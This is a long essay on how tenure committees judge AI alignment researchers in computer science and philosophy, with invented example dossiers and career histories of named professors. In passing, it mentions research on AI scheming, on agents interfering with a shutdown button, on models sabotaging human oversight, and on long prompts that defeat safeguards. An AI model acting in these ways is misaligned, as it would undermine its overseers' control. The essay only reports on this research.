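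Such an article can still be widely read and used. An alignment professor who worked on one would need to show which part was hers, especially if it had dozens of authors. Amato and colleagues suggest contribution statements for this purpose in interdisciplinary team research, and they would work here too. They also recommend that a department put in writing how it will fairly assess someone whose field has different norms. An alignment candidate can plan around that document if she gets it when she is hired, but it will look like an excuse if the department writes it in her sixth year.

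### arXiv's new rule and the outlets for conceptual work

Conceptual research is now harder to post as a preprint. In *Attention Authors* (2025), a notice of 31 October, arXiv announced that its computer science section would consider review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. A review article surveys existing research, and a position paper argues for a view. Workshop acceptance is generally not enough.

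arXiv had never officially accepted either type, according to The Decoder, an online publication about AI, but its moderators used to let some through. The tighter rule followed a wave of AI-generated submissions, and arXiv may extend it to other subjects if they have the same problem. Ordinary research papers are exempt, including those on the social effects of technology.

An alignment paper that reports an experiment or proves a theorem should therefore pass moderation. A paper that argues, without either, that future AI systems would probably deceive their developers might strike a moderator as a position paper. Its author would then have to get it accepted before posting it, and would lose the early citations and the public date that protects her claim to the idea. This could hurt a candidate in her fifth year, whose paper might have no readers by the time the department asks for letters.

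University repositories are a partial alternative to arXiv. The Stanford Digital Repository invites Stanford authors to deposit the papers that arXiv now turns away, and gives each one a DOI, a permanent identifier that makes it easy to cite. Depositing a paper there doesn't add any review.

arXiv has also become stricter about careless use of AI. Authors who submit unchecked output from a language model, such as references to papers that don't exist, risk a year's suspension, as CERN Courier (2026) reports. After that, a reputable peer-reviewed outlet must accept any further paper before the author can post it on arXiv, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*. A suspension would be especially damaging for an assistant professor who depends on arXiv to make her work known before tenure.

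Conceptual papers do have at least one new reviewed outlet. NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference that every computer science department knows, opened a track for position papers in 2025. A paper accepted there has passed peer review and should also satisfy arXiv's rule. But in the first year, so many reviewers failed to deliver their reviews that the organisers needed emergency replacements, decisions came late, and some authors missed the deadline to submit their rejected papers elsewhere. For 2026, the organisers planned to withhold reviews from authors who were late with the reviews they owed, whichever track they had submitted to. It is too early to know whether tenure committees will give a NeurIPS position paper the same weight as a NeurIPS research paper.

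Some computing conferences have also developed "alt" tracks, in which a broader community reviews the papers, a process Amato and colleagues compare to crowdsourcing. An alt track might accept an unusual alignment paper that ordinary reviewers would reject for not fitting their area, but committees will probably trust that acceptance less.

Journals or conferences devoted to alignment would address the problem that reviewers often don't know the subject. One participant in the study by Zhou and colleagues works on AI and law, and reviewers in each field often told him to submit to the other. Alignment papers that combine philosophy with machine learning could easily meet the same response. A specialist journal would avoid this. But it would start without a reputation, and its reviewers would come from the small community whose independence a tenure committee may already doubt.

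### Would influence alone be enough?

One could argue that an alignment candidate doesn't need peer-reviewed publications, because tenure rewards influence on a field and experts can tell whether research has been influential wherever it appeared.

Amato and colleagues call the impact of a researcher's ideas and scholarship on the field the fundamental basis for achievement in research, but they also expect a substantial scholarly contribution, which influence does not guarantee. Adam Gleave, who founded the safety organisation FAR.AI, told Transformer that researchers have less incentive to publish at conferences if their standing mostly depends on "how many Twitter likes you get". Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what individual parts of a model do. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in this field "misguided"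 and attributes the surge to the views of Anthropic's leaders and the donors around them. He may be wrong, but citation counts couldn't settle the matter, because papers on a fashionable topic get cited whether or not the topic is worth pursuing.

The second step is stronger. A letter writer who reads a candidate's three best papers in full may well judge them more carefully than a conference reviewer. Several of the researchers Zhou and colleagues interviewed had received short, unhelpful reviews, sometimes from people outside their specialty. Zorn and colleagues describe worse problems, including collusion between authors and members of conference committees. They also mention huge conferences whose organisers knew some committee members only by an email address. Acceptance at such a conference is an unreliable sign of quality, and a tenure committee can learn very little from one rejection.

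Letters may not be independent of the candidate or of each other. Transformer quotes critics of research on scheming (AI systems secretly pursuing their own goals). The critics complained that a small, overlapping set of authors from one tight-knit community had written most of the papers claiming to find it, and warned of groupthink. If all five letters came from such a community, a campus committee couldn't tell whether the writers had reached the same opinion separately or picked it up from each other.

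Conference reviewers are more likely to be strangers to the candidate, and many conferences hide authors' names from them. Reviewers can still sometimes identify the authors, especially when a paper is already online. Zhou and colleagues cite a study in which more than a third of reviewers at two leading computer science conferences admitted searching the internet for their assigned papers. Even so, the candidate's department does not pick conference reviewers, and they do not know that a tenure case will depend on their opinion.

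It therefore goes too far to conclude that the venue should not matter. A campus committee member from another field can reasonably give some weight to the candidate's papers having been accepted by several sets of outside reviewers, as long as she does not treat it as proof. If a preprint is already famous, reviewers' approval adds little. If the dossier contains no reviewed work at all, the case depends entirely on the letters, and the committee has nothing to weigh against a hostile one.

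### Why many researchers don't submit

Researchers outside academia told Krueger that they lacked the need, know-how and time to publish academically. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, adds that someone who expects human-level AI within two years might feel there is no time to stand around writing. These reasons are understandable for someone who never wants a university job, but an assistant professor doesn't have the same freedom. She could, however, make up for a lack of know-how by working with a colleague who has published at machine-learning conferences.

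On LessWrong, some researchers who have published in academic venues dispute the claim that much alignment research is unpublishable, saying this is rarely true. In their experience, reviewers respect new work once authors explain the idea more fully and justify their claims better. They concede that computer scientists are too dismissive of speculative and conceptual research, and that machine-learning reviewers overvalue new algorithms and undervalue careful tests of existing systems. Because these researchers did get published, their account may make the process sound easier than it is.

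Other forum users object that converting a post into a conference paper takes time away from new research, and they worry that it will push people towards questions that reviewers already like. That seems a real danger, particularly for exploratory work. But a candidate could post rough ideas on a forum, see which ones hold up in the comments, and write up only the best for a conference.

### Two invented dossiers

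This invented example assumes the procedure at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. Rowan and Ellis are assistant professors of computer science who have had the same eighteen ideas. Each has published eleven of them as forum posts, one as a non-archival workshop paper and six as preprints. Rowan never submitted her preprints anywhere, but Ellis submitted his to good conferences, which accepted all six.

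The difference first matters at the mid-term review in the third year, when the department tells Rowan in writing that she has no peer-reviewed papers from her time there. She has two or three years left. Even a fast conference takes about three months to decide, and a couple of rejections could use up a year, but she could still get several papers accepted if she started at once. She decides to keep working on new ideas instead.

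When the department prepares the dossiers, Ellis puts an asterisk beside six papers. Rowan puts an asterisk beside none of hers, and most of her list goes under "Other". For its own evaluation of Ellis, the department picks two conference papers and explains what they contributed. For Rowan, it picks the same two papers as preprints and also has to explain why no conference reviewed them.

The external letters widen the gap. Ellis's conference papers have reached professors in neighbouring areas of machine learning, and some of them have cited his work. Rowan's keenest readers work at companies and nonprofits, and several have written papers with her, so the department can't rely on them for most of its letters and has to ask professors who have never read her work. They like her ideas, which are the same as Ellis's, but they can't say much about her influence. One of them points out that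 her best-known method closely resembles an older one that she doesn't cite. A conference reviewer made the same complaint to Ellis two years earlier, and he added the comparison and changed his claims.

The department's tenured members can read the work themselves. Ellis gets nearly all their votes. Rowan gets a narrow majority, because some colleagues think the quality of her ideas should decide the matter and others worry about the letter on the older method. The head sends both cases forward, although he could have decided not to send Rowan's.

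The college committee and then the campus committee see six papers from selective conferences in Ellis's file, and five letters that agree with the department. Rowan's file contains a split vote, favourable but rather general letters, and one specific criticism that no committee member can assess. Her case could succeed or fail, and her department head might save it by writing a persuasive answer to the criticism. By the time her file reaches the provost, it has gained more opinions about the same letters but no new evidence about her research.

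This could reverse if one of Rowan's preprints had thousands of citations and several companies had adopted the method. Professors with no connection to her would know her work well, and she could probably do without the conference. Ellis's advantage would also shrink if his six papers had appeared at obscure conferences and nobody had used them.

The example is too generous to Ellis in one respect. Writing six conference papers, revising them and answering reviewers would have taken him many months, so realistically he might have had fourteen ideas instead of eighteen. But a committee that follows the CRA's advice reads only a candidate's best three to five pieces of work, so it probably wouldn't notice the missing four.

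## What do the careers of alignment professors show?

Universities don't publish tenure dossiers, so outsiders can't check how a real committee treated someone like Rowan or Ellis. But professors post their CVs online and departments announce promotions, and these records show roughly when someone took up alignment and where they work now.

The eight people in the table have all held professorships in the United States, Canada or Britain, and have worked on alignment or closely related questions at a university or an AI company. They were chosen to include both established professors who turned to alignment and people who already worked on it when a university hired them, so the table can't show how common any career path is. A dash marks missing evidence.

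| Professor | University post | Reviewed and unreviewed work | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | Berkeley, computer science; had tenure before he turned to alignment | Mainstream AI research came first | Founded Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence in 2016 |
| David Duvenaud | Toronto, computer science and statistics, from 2016 | 12 refereed papers by the end of 2015 and 49 by the end of 2021; almost nothing left as a preprint | Associate professor, back from Anthropic |
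| Samuel Bowman | New York University (NYU), linguistics and data science, from 2016 | Refereed research on language models before tenure, around 2022 | Associate professor on long-term leave at Anthropic |
| Roger Grosse | Toronto, computer science, by 2017 | Research on neural networks first, with some safety projects as an assistant professor | Associate professor and Anthropic employee |
| Jacob Steinhardt | Berkeley, statistics | – | Associate professor and head of a nonprofit, Transluce |
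| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | MIT, electrical engineering and computer science, from 2021 | Alignment research from the start; no tenure decision yet | Associate professor without tenure |
| Ben Levinstein | Illinois (Urbana-Champaign), philosophy | – | Due to leave for Anthropic in autumn 2026 |
| David Krueger | Cambridge from 2021, Montreal from 2024 | Dozens of academic papers over his career | Assistant professor, on leave for 2026 |

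### What they had published

There is no public evidence that any of the eight won tenure mainly on preprints, workshop papers or forum posts. Duvenaud's record is the best documented, and it looks like an extreme version of Ellis's. His CV, *David Kristjanson Duvenaud*, lists 12 refereed papers from before 2016, the year he joined Toronto, and 49 by the end of 2021, not counting one duplicate entry. Over the same period it lists nine workshop papers and one item under preprints and technical reports. He won a best paper award at NeurIPS in 2018. He still lacked tenure not long before 2022, when he won a Sloan Research Fellowship. According to Universities Canada's *David Duvenaud*, he was too old for the fellowship until a rule change opened it to anyone without tenure.

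Almost none of those papers concerned alignment. Duvenaud worked on generative models, differential equations and chemical design. The first paper on his list clearly close to AI safety dates from 2023 and is about checking which data a developer used to train a model. His homepage now gives more space to technical reports and preprints, including a 2025 report, co-authored with Krueger, on how people could gradually lose influence to AI. But he still publishes at the main machine-learning conferences, most recently in 2026.

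Bowman received tenure at about the time he started a leave at Anthropic, in summer 2022. Just before the tenure news, his homepage lists a refereed conference presentation of a reading-comprehension benchmark and grants from the National Science Foundation, Google and Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy is close to effective altruism, and its funding evidently did not prevent him from getting tenure, though he also had a competitive federal grant. He announced a new AI safety group at NYU only after he received tenure.

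Hadfield-Menell and Steinhardt are more informative, because neither had a long earlier career in another subject to rely on. MIT EECS's *Department of EECS announces 2025 promotions and appointments* (2025) describes Hadfield-Menell's research as "agent alignment" and mentions his seminar on the topic. MIT promoted him to associate professor without tenure, an ordinary step there that six of his colleagues took on the same day. MIT AeroAstro's *The tenured engineers of 2026* (2026) covers the ten engineering faculty who received tenure the following year. He was not among them, so his tenure decision is presumably still to come.

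According to the Hertz Foundation's *Jacob Steinhardt*, Steinhardt is an associate professor at Berkeley whose main aim is to make machine-learning systems reliable and aligned with human values. Associate professors at American universities usually have tenure. If he does, he probably comes closest of the eight to having earned it for alignment research. But his topics include robustness and security, which a tenure committee could have judged as ordinary machine learning without forming an opinion about alignment.

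The sample is biased towards people who succeeded. People who are denied tenure have little reason to announce it. Others expect to be denied, perhaps after a discouraging mid-term review, and leave for a company before the decision. Outsiders would struggle to identify most of the assistant professors in Kaminski and Geisler's study who were never promoted where they started.

The bias also starts earlier, because a researcher who has published only on forums would rarely be shortlisted for a faculty job. Hardly any such candidates come up for tenure, so there would be few examples of them getting it even if tenure committees were quite open to unreviewed work. The eight careers show that refereed papers are a reliable route to tenure, but they are much weaker evidence about whether another route exists.

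### Conventional work first, alignment later

An alignment researcher who followed the usual advice to stay mainstream until tenure would spend about six years on a topic such as faster training methods, then switch to alignment once the university could no longer easily dismiss her.

Several of these professors seem to have done that, but the timing is ambiguous. When Grosse was still an assistant professor, he said in the Future of Life Institute's profile *Roger Grosse* that he planned to move his work towards safety as far as he could without lowering its standard. His group was working on getting neural networks to give answers that people can easily check. Grosse now cites the speed of AI progress as his reason for focusing on alignment, and doesn't mention tenure. He, Duvenaud and Bowman all reached the usual tenure stage at about the time large language models took off, so they might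 have changed direction anyway.

One participant in an online discussion of academic careers had noticed few computer science professors switching research topics after tenure. They guessed that top departments grant tenure to about 80% of candidates, which would leave a typical assistant professor room for some less popular research, though not for a topic that nobody in the department or elsewhere cared about. This is an informal impression, but Grosse's case fits it better than it fits the idea of a sudden change of subject after tenure.

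Waiting for tenure has serious drawbacks for anyone who already wants to work on alignment. Someone who starts a tenure-track job in autumn 2026 can expect a decision in about 2032. If she takes her first alignment student then, and the PhD takes five years, the student finishes in 2037. Her earlier students will have trained in another subject, and most people who know her work will be in that subject. She may also no longer want to switch, having built her laboratory and reputation around something else.

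Research from the early years can still help with alignment later. Grosse spent his studying how training shapes neural networks, and he now uses that knowledge to work out which training examples caused a surprising behaviour in a model. A candidate who can find a problem like this, respectable in machine learning and useful for alignment, doesn't need to wait. The advice to wait makes most sense for people whose alignment ideas are too speculative to get past reviewers, though they would also lose the most by following it.

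### Krueger's case for academia

Krueger trained in deep learning in Montreal and spent part of 2018 as an intern on DeepMind's safety team. When Cambridge offered him a tenure-track post, he explained in a forum post, *AI x-risk reduction* (2021), why he preferred it to industry. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, which includes human extinction.

He accepted that companies offer more resources and fewer duties outside research. They will also probably build the most powerful AI systems, so their employees may influence how those systems are developed and used. But he estimated that he could produce about ten new researchers in five years as a professor, compared with about three in industry, and he expected the difference to compound as those researchers trained others. He also disliked coding, had more ideas than he could pursue alone and did not want a boss.

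His remaining reasons were political. He thought a professor at a leading university had higher status than a company scientist, and that many academics regarded technology company employees as sell-outs. He believed that radical rules were probably necessary, and companies would not support employees who campaigned for rules that threatened the business. Tenure would also give him more security than a company job.

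Readers challenged several of these points. One found the political argument the most persuasive but doubted the mentoring argument, arguing that students could get general research training from any PhD programme and that good research attracts people to a field by giving them problems to work on. This reader also thought that early research mattered more than later research and that industry allowed faster progress. Another pointed out that posts at the top 20 universities are extremely hard to get. Krueger had been willing to move anywhere in the world, but would have reconsidered academia if no university in roughly the top 100 had wanted him.

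A reader who worried about computing power predicted that safety professors in natural language processing might achieve little directly and have their main influence through graduates who joined companies. Krueger suggested industry partnerships, government funding and experiments on small models. He also conceded that someone inside the company that builds transformative AI would have more influence than a professor, though it is hard to know which company that will be.

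His estimate of ten researchers was optimistic if it meant PhD graduates, because Cambridge limited him to eight doctoral students at a time and a new professor's first students take several years to graduate. But about a year into the job, he said he was enjoying it tremendously and had no trouble raising money. His main doubt was that he expected to use only about $1 million a year as a professor, when donors had so much to spend that it seemed worth thinking about how to use ten times that.

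He stayed at Cambridge until 2024. During that time he initiated a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI and was a research director on the founding team of the UK government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. According to Mattila in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, an interview in the magazine Merion West, he left the institute in early 2024 after six months. He has since called many of the methods in use "silly".

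Krueger then moved to the University of Montreal. Mila's page *David Scott Krueger* lists him as an assistant professor there. Britain has no tenure in the American sense, and after three years at Cambridge he started again at the same rank, so he has had to wait for the job security he had hoped for. In 2025 he founded Evitable, a nonprofit that aims to end the race to develop superintelligence. Krueger says on his homepage that he is on leave from the university for 2026 and not accepting new students.

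This is a good test of only part of his argument. He did use his standing as a professor to campaign, and it is hard to imagine an AI company employing someone who, as Mattila reports, suggests an end to the production of advanced AI chips. His argument about mentoring has held up less well, because he is on leave and taking no new students, and so has given up, at least for now, the advantage he put first in 2021. He might reply that he always expected to have more impact by influencing others than through his own research, and that public campaigning is another way to influence them.

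### Leaves, departures and second jobs

Four of the eight have worked for Anthropic, on different terms. From June 2023 to October 2024, Duvenaud led a team of five there that designed tests of whether the company's models were dangerous. He then returned to Toronto. Grosse combines his professorship with a job on Anthropic's alignment team. Bowman has been away from NYU since 2022, and in the Foresight Institute's *Samuel Bowman* he refers to the time "when I was active at NYU".

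Levinstein was a tenured associate professor at Urbana-Champaign, on leave at Anthropic, when the philosophy blog Leiter Reports reported that he would not come back (*Levinstein from Illinois/Urbana to Anthropic (!)*, 2026). Asked in the post whether any tenured philosopher had left for an AI company before, one reader cited Lisa Miracchi Titus, who the reader said had given up tenure at the University of Denver to work at Meta. Under Urbana-Champaign's rules, the philosophy department now needs approval to refill Levinstein's position, and it does not have to hire another specialist in AI.

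Leave is better for a department than resignation, but the department may lose much of the benefit of the post while the professor still holds it. Bowman, like Krueger, stopped accepting new students, although he continued to advise some research at NYU. His Alignment Research Group is still active. NYU (2026) announced in July that Microsoft had given the group $25,000 and chosen it for a network of outside experts who look for weaknesses in AI systems. NYU still named Bowman as one of the group's leaders, but he says he led it only from 2022 to 2024. If he is right, the group has survived without a founder's daily attention, probably because other faculty were already involved.

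A dual appointment, in which a professor works for a university and a company at the same time, is meant to avoid a complete break. These posts were already becoming more common in AI when the Computing Community Consortium (2019), a committee of the Computing Research Association (CRA), interviewed deans, department heads and people at companies. In the CRA's *Breadth of Practices in Academia-Industry Relationships* (2025), workshop participants recommended dual appointments as one workable answer to problems such as scarce computing power and mismatched incentives. The CRA evidently sees risks as well, since its *Computing Research News* (2025) announced a separate report on the "best practices and pitfalls" of dual appointments.

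The University of Washington's computer science school tries to manage those risks by reviewing these arrangements every year, according to UIDP, an organisation that promotes partnerships between universities and companies. The school is less concerned about who owns inventions than about conflict of commitment, where the outside job takes time and attention the professor owes the university. Students who work with a jointly employed professor as part of the professor's company job get an additional faculty adviser. Ed Lazowska, a computer scientist at the school, said there had been no significant problems, but he was describing his own institution.

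A dual appointment gives an alignment professor access to models that universities can't examine. Grosse, Bowman and Duvenaud all co-wrote a 2024 technical report on whether AI models could sabotage human oversight, which tested Anthropic's Claude. Work at a company can also produce refereed papers. The three contributed to a study on using long prompts to defeat a model's safeguards, which NeurIPS accepted.

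It also ties alignment professors to one another. A department seeking an independent letter about one of these three could not comfortably ask the other two, or their many co-authors at Anthropic. This matters little to tenured professors, but an assistant professor with the same arrangement could lose most of her best-qualified letter writers.

### Is a six-year clock too long?

Some alignment researchers reject tenure-track jobs because they expect transformative AI (AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did) within a few years. If it arrives before 2032, a professor who starts now may never benefit from tenure, and her first students may barely have finished. She will also have worked on the wrong problem during any years she spent writing conventional papers to please a committee.

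Forecasts of when general AI will arrive differ too much to settle the matter. In July 2026 the forecasting site Metaculus estimated that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032. The median expert in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) gave 2050, using a demanding definition and assuming that such AI arrives before 2100.

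An assistant professor can do alignment research from her first month, even though she waits six years for the job security of tenure. Short timelines are therefore a strong argument against doing conventional work until tenure, but a much weaker one against a career like Hadfield-Menell's. They still count somewhat against such a career, because teaching and grant applications take time that a company researcher could spend on experiments.

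Krueger replied that academia began to look clearly better over a horizon of five to ten years, or ten to fifteen for someone who had not yet started a PhD. He thought a person would have to be very confident that transformative AI would arrive sooner to prefer industry. He was pessimistic about anyone's chances if it did, and preferred to work on slower scenarios, where he thought people could do more to affect the outcome.

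In a later exchange, another researcher argued that this gets the priorities backwards. If the field keeps growing at its present pace, far more people will have worked on alignment by the time transformative AI arrives if it takes 20 years than if it takes five, so one person's contribution counts for more in the five-year case. The researcher guessed that crowding makes work aimed a decade later about 20 times less valuable, but that better odds of success double its value, leaving it ten times less valuable. Someone else suggested a factor of three to five per decade.

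At a factor of ten per decade, a six-year delay divides the value of the work by about four. At three to five, it divides the value by roughly two to two and a half. Krueger estimates that a professor trains about three times as many researchers as someone in industry, which would roughly offset the loss from the delay. All of these numbers are guesses, and the field can't keep growing at this rate for decades. But the comparison shows that a person could accept fairly short timelines and still reasonably choose a university, provided she expects to train many people and starts on alignment immediately.

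People unsure about timelines also have a reason to try for a faculty job first, because that choice is easier to reverse. Duvenaud went to a company and came back to the same professorship. The CRA's hiring figures suggest that starting at a company and becoming a professor later is harder.

Someone confident that timelines are short could look for a research post outside the tenure system. At Cambridge, Krueger noticed that people in such posts could supervise students and run a group without having to teach. They had less prestige and job security, but a researcher who expects transformative AI before 2032 has little reason to sacrifice much for a permanent job that would begin that year.

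## What does a philosophy department count, and which alignment work fits there?

Ben Levinstein was the only one of the eight professors with a post in a philosophy department. A philosophy department can give an alignment researcher tenure for arguments, without experiments or software, and with far fewer publications than a computer scientist usually has. But it expects most of those publications to be journal articles, and the leading philosophy journals accept only 2–3% of submissions.

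### Six articles in six years

Arizona State University's *Tenure and Promotion Guidelines for Philosophy* (2024) set no fixed number of publications, but advise candidates to aim for at least six, some in highly regarded peer-reviewed journals. A monograph (a book-length study of one subject) is not the norm at this stage. Under Saint Louis University's *Rank and Tenure Procedures and Criteria* (2026), a philosopher needs the equivalent of five to seven peer-reviewed articles, or a monograph of at least five chapters, since starting the job. The department would accept fewer than five articles only if they were of the highest quality and unusually influential. By comparison, Duvenaud added 37 refereed papers to his CV in his first six years at Toronto.

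Conference papers, the main kind of publication in computing, count for little in philosophy, where a conference is mostly a place to give a talk. Arizona State expects candidates to speak at conferences, but does not accept talks as a substitute for publishing. Saint Louis groups talks with papers under review as "unpublished efforts", which may carry less weight than publications. A preprint would presumably go in the same category. An alignment paper at NeurIPS is harder to classify, because it has passed peer review at a selective venue that most philosophers have never had to judge. It would probably help, but a candidate with six NeurIPS papers and no journal articles would be taking a serious risk.

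Other departments vary in strictness. At California State University, Northridge, the philosophy department's *Tenure Track Personnel Criteria, Policies, and Procedures* (2024) counts only peer-reviewed publication as a significant contribution. Hamilton College also gives some credit, though generally less, for work without peer review and for papers circulating among colleagues. Under Wesleyan University's *The Philosophy Department's Tenure Expectations* (2015), the department decides whether research is philosophically significant, with advice from outside experts. Whether an unusual alignment paper is rewarded or dismissed as not philosophy could therefore depend on how sympathetic the department is.

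### Low acceptance rates and slow reviews

Six articles is a harder target than it may sound, because philosophy journals have low acceptance rates. PJIP (2024), a project that collects statistics on philosophy journals, found an average acceptance rate of 21.1% across 50 journals in 2023. The rate was 1.5% at Ethics, 2.2% at the Philosophical Review and 3.3% at Philosophy and Public Affairs. The CRA's example of a very competitive computing conference accepts just under 20% of papers, about the average for these 50 philosophy journals.

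A figure that circulated among philosophers in 2025 exaggerates how rarely journals accept papers. *Philosophy's Journal Problem Captured in One Number* (2025), on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, reported that the Journal of Philosophy had received 403 submissions in the first half of the year and accepted one. Daily Nous later added a correction because the count left out papers submitted in 2024. The journal was also still considering 108 of the new submissions and had asked for revisions to nine others. The philosopher Brian Weatherson noted in a comment that it had accepted about 90% of revised papers the year before. An older group of submissions is a better guide once a journal has decided on nearly all of them. The philosopher David Wallace pointed out that by April 2024, Ethics had decided on all but one of the 510 papers it received in 2022, and had accepted ten.

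Journals in the PJIP survey took an average of 14 days to reject a paper without outside review and 95 days to complete an outside review. If three journals review a paper and reject it before a fourth accepts it, the reviews alone take about a year. Authors report much longer waits at some leading journals, including an average of 7.7 months at the *Journal of Philosophy* in the APA Journal Surveys. But these authors chose to report their experiences, and about 22% of their papers were accepted, so they are clearly not typical. Philosophers cause part of the delay, because they agreed to only 44% of the review requests that PJIP counted.

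A selective journal can still decide quickly. Political Philosophy received 374 submissions in 2024, accepted 7% and made 99% of its decisions within three months, according to Daily Nous' *The First Year of Political Philosophy (the Journal)*. Departments also allow for delays. At the third-year mid-term review, Saint Louis expects most candidates to have only a few articles accepted, perhaps one or two, as long as they are clearly writing and submitting more. A philosopher with several alignment papers under review at that point would be in much less trouble than Rowan was in computer science.

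Journal review is slow, so a test of a particular model may look dated by the time it appears in print. An argument about what it would mean for any AI system to follow human intentions should still be relevant, which makes it a more sensible choice for a philosopher.

### How alignment papers get into philosophy journals

Alignment overlaps with several established parts of philosophy. The connection isn't new, since Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute was part of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. Political philosophers and ethicists ask what an AI system should be aligned to. Philosophers of mind ask whether such a system has goals or beliefs, and decision theorists study how a rational agent would act on its goals and beliefs. *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), by William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, is about how to act when you don't know which moral theory is correct. Anyone who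 has to choose an AI system's values faces the same problem.

Philosophers also write about the moral status of AI, meaning whether people could have duties to AI systems for the systems' own sake. This is a separate subject from alignment, but the two can conflict. In Observer's *The Philosophers Shaping Today’s Most Powerful A.I. at Top Firms* (2026), the neuroscientist Anil Seth warned that granting AI systems rights too early could make it harder to control them and keep them aligned with society.

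Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, published in Minds and Machines in 2020, shows how a philosopher can start from a vague phrase like "aligning AI with what humans want." Gabriel pointed out that this could mean following a person's instructions, her intentions, the preferences her choices reveal, the preferences she would have if better informed, her interests, or her values. An AI system that obeys instructions to the letter may defeat the intention behind them, and one that satisfies a person's preferences may harm her interests. Gabriel then argued that, because people disagree so much about morality, the main task is to find principles for AI that people with different beliefs could accept as fair. Political philosophers have sought such principles for states for decades, so a referee could judge the argument without knowing how to train a model.

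Elliott Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), in Philosophical Studies, treats a problem from alignment research as one in decision theory. The problem is to design an AI agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. This is hard because an agent that prefers to keep running has a reason to prevent the pressing, while one that prefers to be off has a reason to cause it. Thornley proved three theorems which suggest that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often interfere with the button, even to their own detriment. In the subtitle, he calls this a puzzle "for decision theorists", and they can check the proofs without any opinion on how soon such agents will exist.

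Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann even published experiments in the same journal. Other researchers had proposed ways to detect whether a language model believes a statement by examining its internal activity, which might one day reveal when a model is lying. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024), Levinstein and Herrmann tested two of these methods and found that they failed in basic ways, for example when a sentence contained the word "not". But most of the paper is recognisably philosophy. They discuss whether language models could have beliefs before presenting the experiments, and afterwards they give conceptual reasons to expect the methods to fail.

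Philosophical Studies has also run a special issue on AI safety. Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, edited it with Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, a philosopher at Rutgers University–Newark. Guest editors who know the field can find suitable referees, which should spare authors some of the confused reviews that interdisciplinary work attracts. But a sceptical tenure committee might question the issue's independence because the head of an advocacy and research organisation helped edit it.

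The journal also publishes critics of the field. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to examine Bostrom's claim that AI systems with very different final goals tend to seek the same things, such as resources and self-preservation. He found some support for parts of the claim, but concluded that the claim gives at best weak support to the prediction of catastrophe. So a philosopher can publish on alignment without endorsing the field's usual conclusions, which may reassure colleagues who suspect the field is a movement. The number of alignment papers these journals rejected is unknown, so the published ones may make acceptance look easier than it is.

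### Work that fits badly

An experiment that doesn't bear on a philosophical question is hard to publish in a philosophy journal. If a paper reports that a new training method makes a model lie 10% less often, a philosophy referee can say little about whether the method is sound or the improvement matters. Thornley and four co-authors trained simple agents in small simulated worlds to test one of his proposals about shutdown, and in 2024 they released the results as a preprint rather than in a philosophy journal.

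Papers with many authors are a worse fit. Arizona State holds co-authored articles to the same standards as others, but credits each author in proportion to her contribution. Read literally, this gives five equal contributors a fifth of an article each, so each would need 30 such papers to reach six articles. A real committee would probably be less mechanical, but philosophy is still far from machine learning, where long author lists are normal. Saint Louis also avoids requesting external letters from anyone who has written with the candidate in the past five years. A philosopher who joined one large safety evaluation at a company could lose a dozen potential letter writers and get very little credit.

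Forum posts are closer in form to philosophy papers than to machine-learning papers, because they consist mainly of argument. Thornley, for example, has discussed the shutdown problem both on the AI Alignment Forum and in journals. To turn a post into an article, an author has to find out what philosophers have already said about the question, which can take months and sometimes shows that the idea is old. The post itself earns little credit. Saint Louis does consider non-academic publications that apply philosophy to public discourse, weighted by their impact, but a magazine essay on AI would meet that description more easily than a technical post for other alignment researchers.

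Philosophers can post unreviewed work on PhilArchive, an open archive for philosophy, so arXiv's rule against unreviewed position papers in computer science need not delay them as it can delay computer scientists who write conceptual papers.

### How many jobs are there?

Advertisements for philosophy jobs increasingly mention AI. Lassiter (2026), in *AI in the philosophy job market*, searched PhilJobs, the main site for academic philosophy jobs in the English-speaking world, for AI and related terms. He found them in roughly 1% of advertisements in 2013 and 16% in 2025. He estimates that about 11% of the advertisements he counted were not really about AI and that he missed some others. He puts the uncertainty for any one year at 10–15%, so the true share for 2025 would be roughly 14% to 18%.

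In June 2026, Leiter Reports' *The demand for philosophy of AI in job ads* (2026) put the current share above 20%, presumably from Lassiter's incomplete figures for that year. Meyvis (2026), in *AI and the job market for philosophers*, replied that demand was smaller than it looked. On his reading of the same data, the share rose between 2023 and 2025 because departments advertised fewer jobs overall, not because they advertised more jobs in AI. He also noted that the site had carried only a couple of hundred advertisements so far in 2026. A fifth of those would be about 40 jobs, including temporary posts, spread across several countries.

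It is unknown how many of these posts are for alignment researchers. Lassiter's search terms included machine learning, robotics and language models, and he sorted the results by traditional specialisms such as ethics, mind and logic. Individual advertisements suggest that departments mostly have ethics in mind. Baylor University's *Assistant to Associate Professor, Tenure-Track* (2026) is for a specialist in the ethics of technology and AI. Rice University left the main specialism open, but wanted someone to help lead an initiative in the ethics of emerging technologies and responsible AI. San José State University asked for a philosopher of technology, according to the Humanist Discussion Group's *Assistant Professor in Philosophy of Technology*. Someone who works on what AI should be aligned to could apply for all three posts. They would be a harder fit for someone who proves theorems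 about shutdown, though Rice's preference for candidates who could also cover epistemology and the philosophy of science might help.

All three of these posts are tenure-track. In Lassiter's data, 2016 was the last complete year in which more AI-related advertisements were for fixed-term posts than for tenure-track ones. He takes this as a strong sign that departments see AI as a long-term investment. But he appears to count postdocs separately from other fixed-term posts, so the two kinds of temporary job together may still outnumber tenure-track ones. Philosophers can also find posts outside a department's ordinary hiring plan, for example through Maryland's AI institute or Western University's chair in ethics and technology.

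### Does AI hiring distort philosophy?

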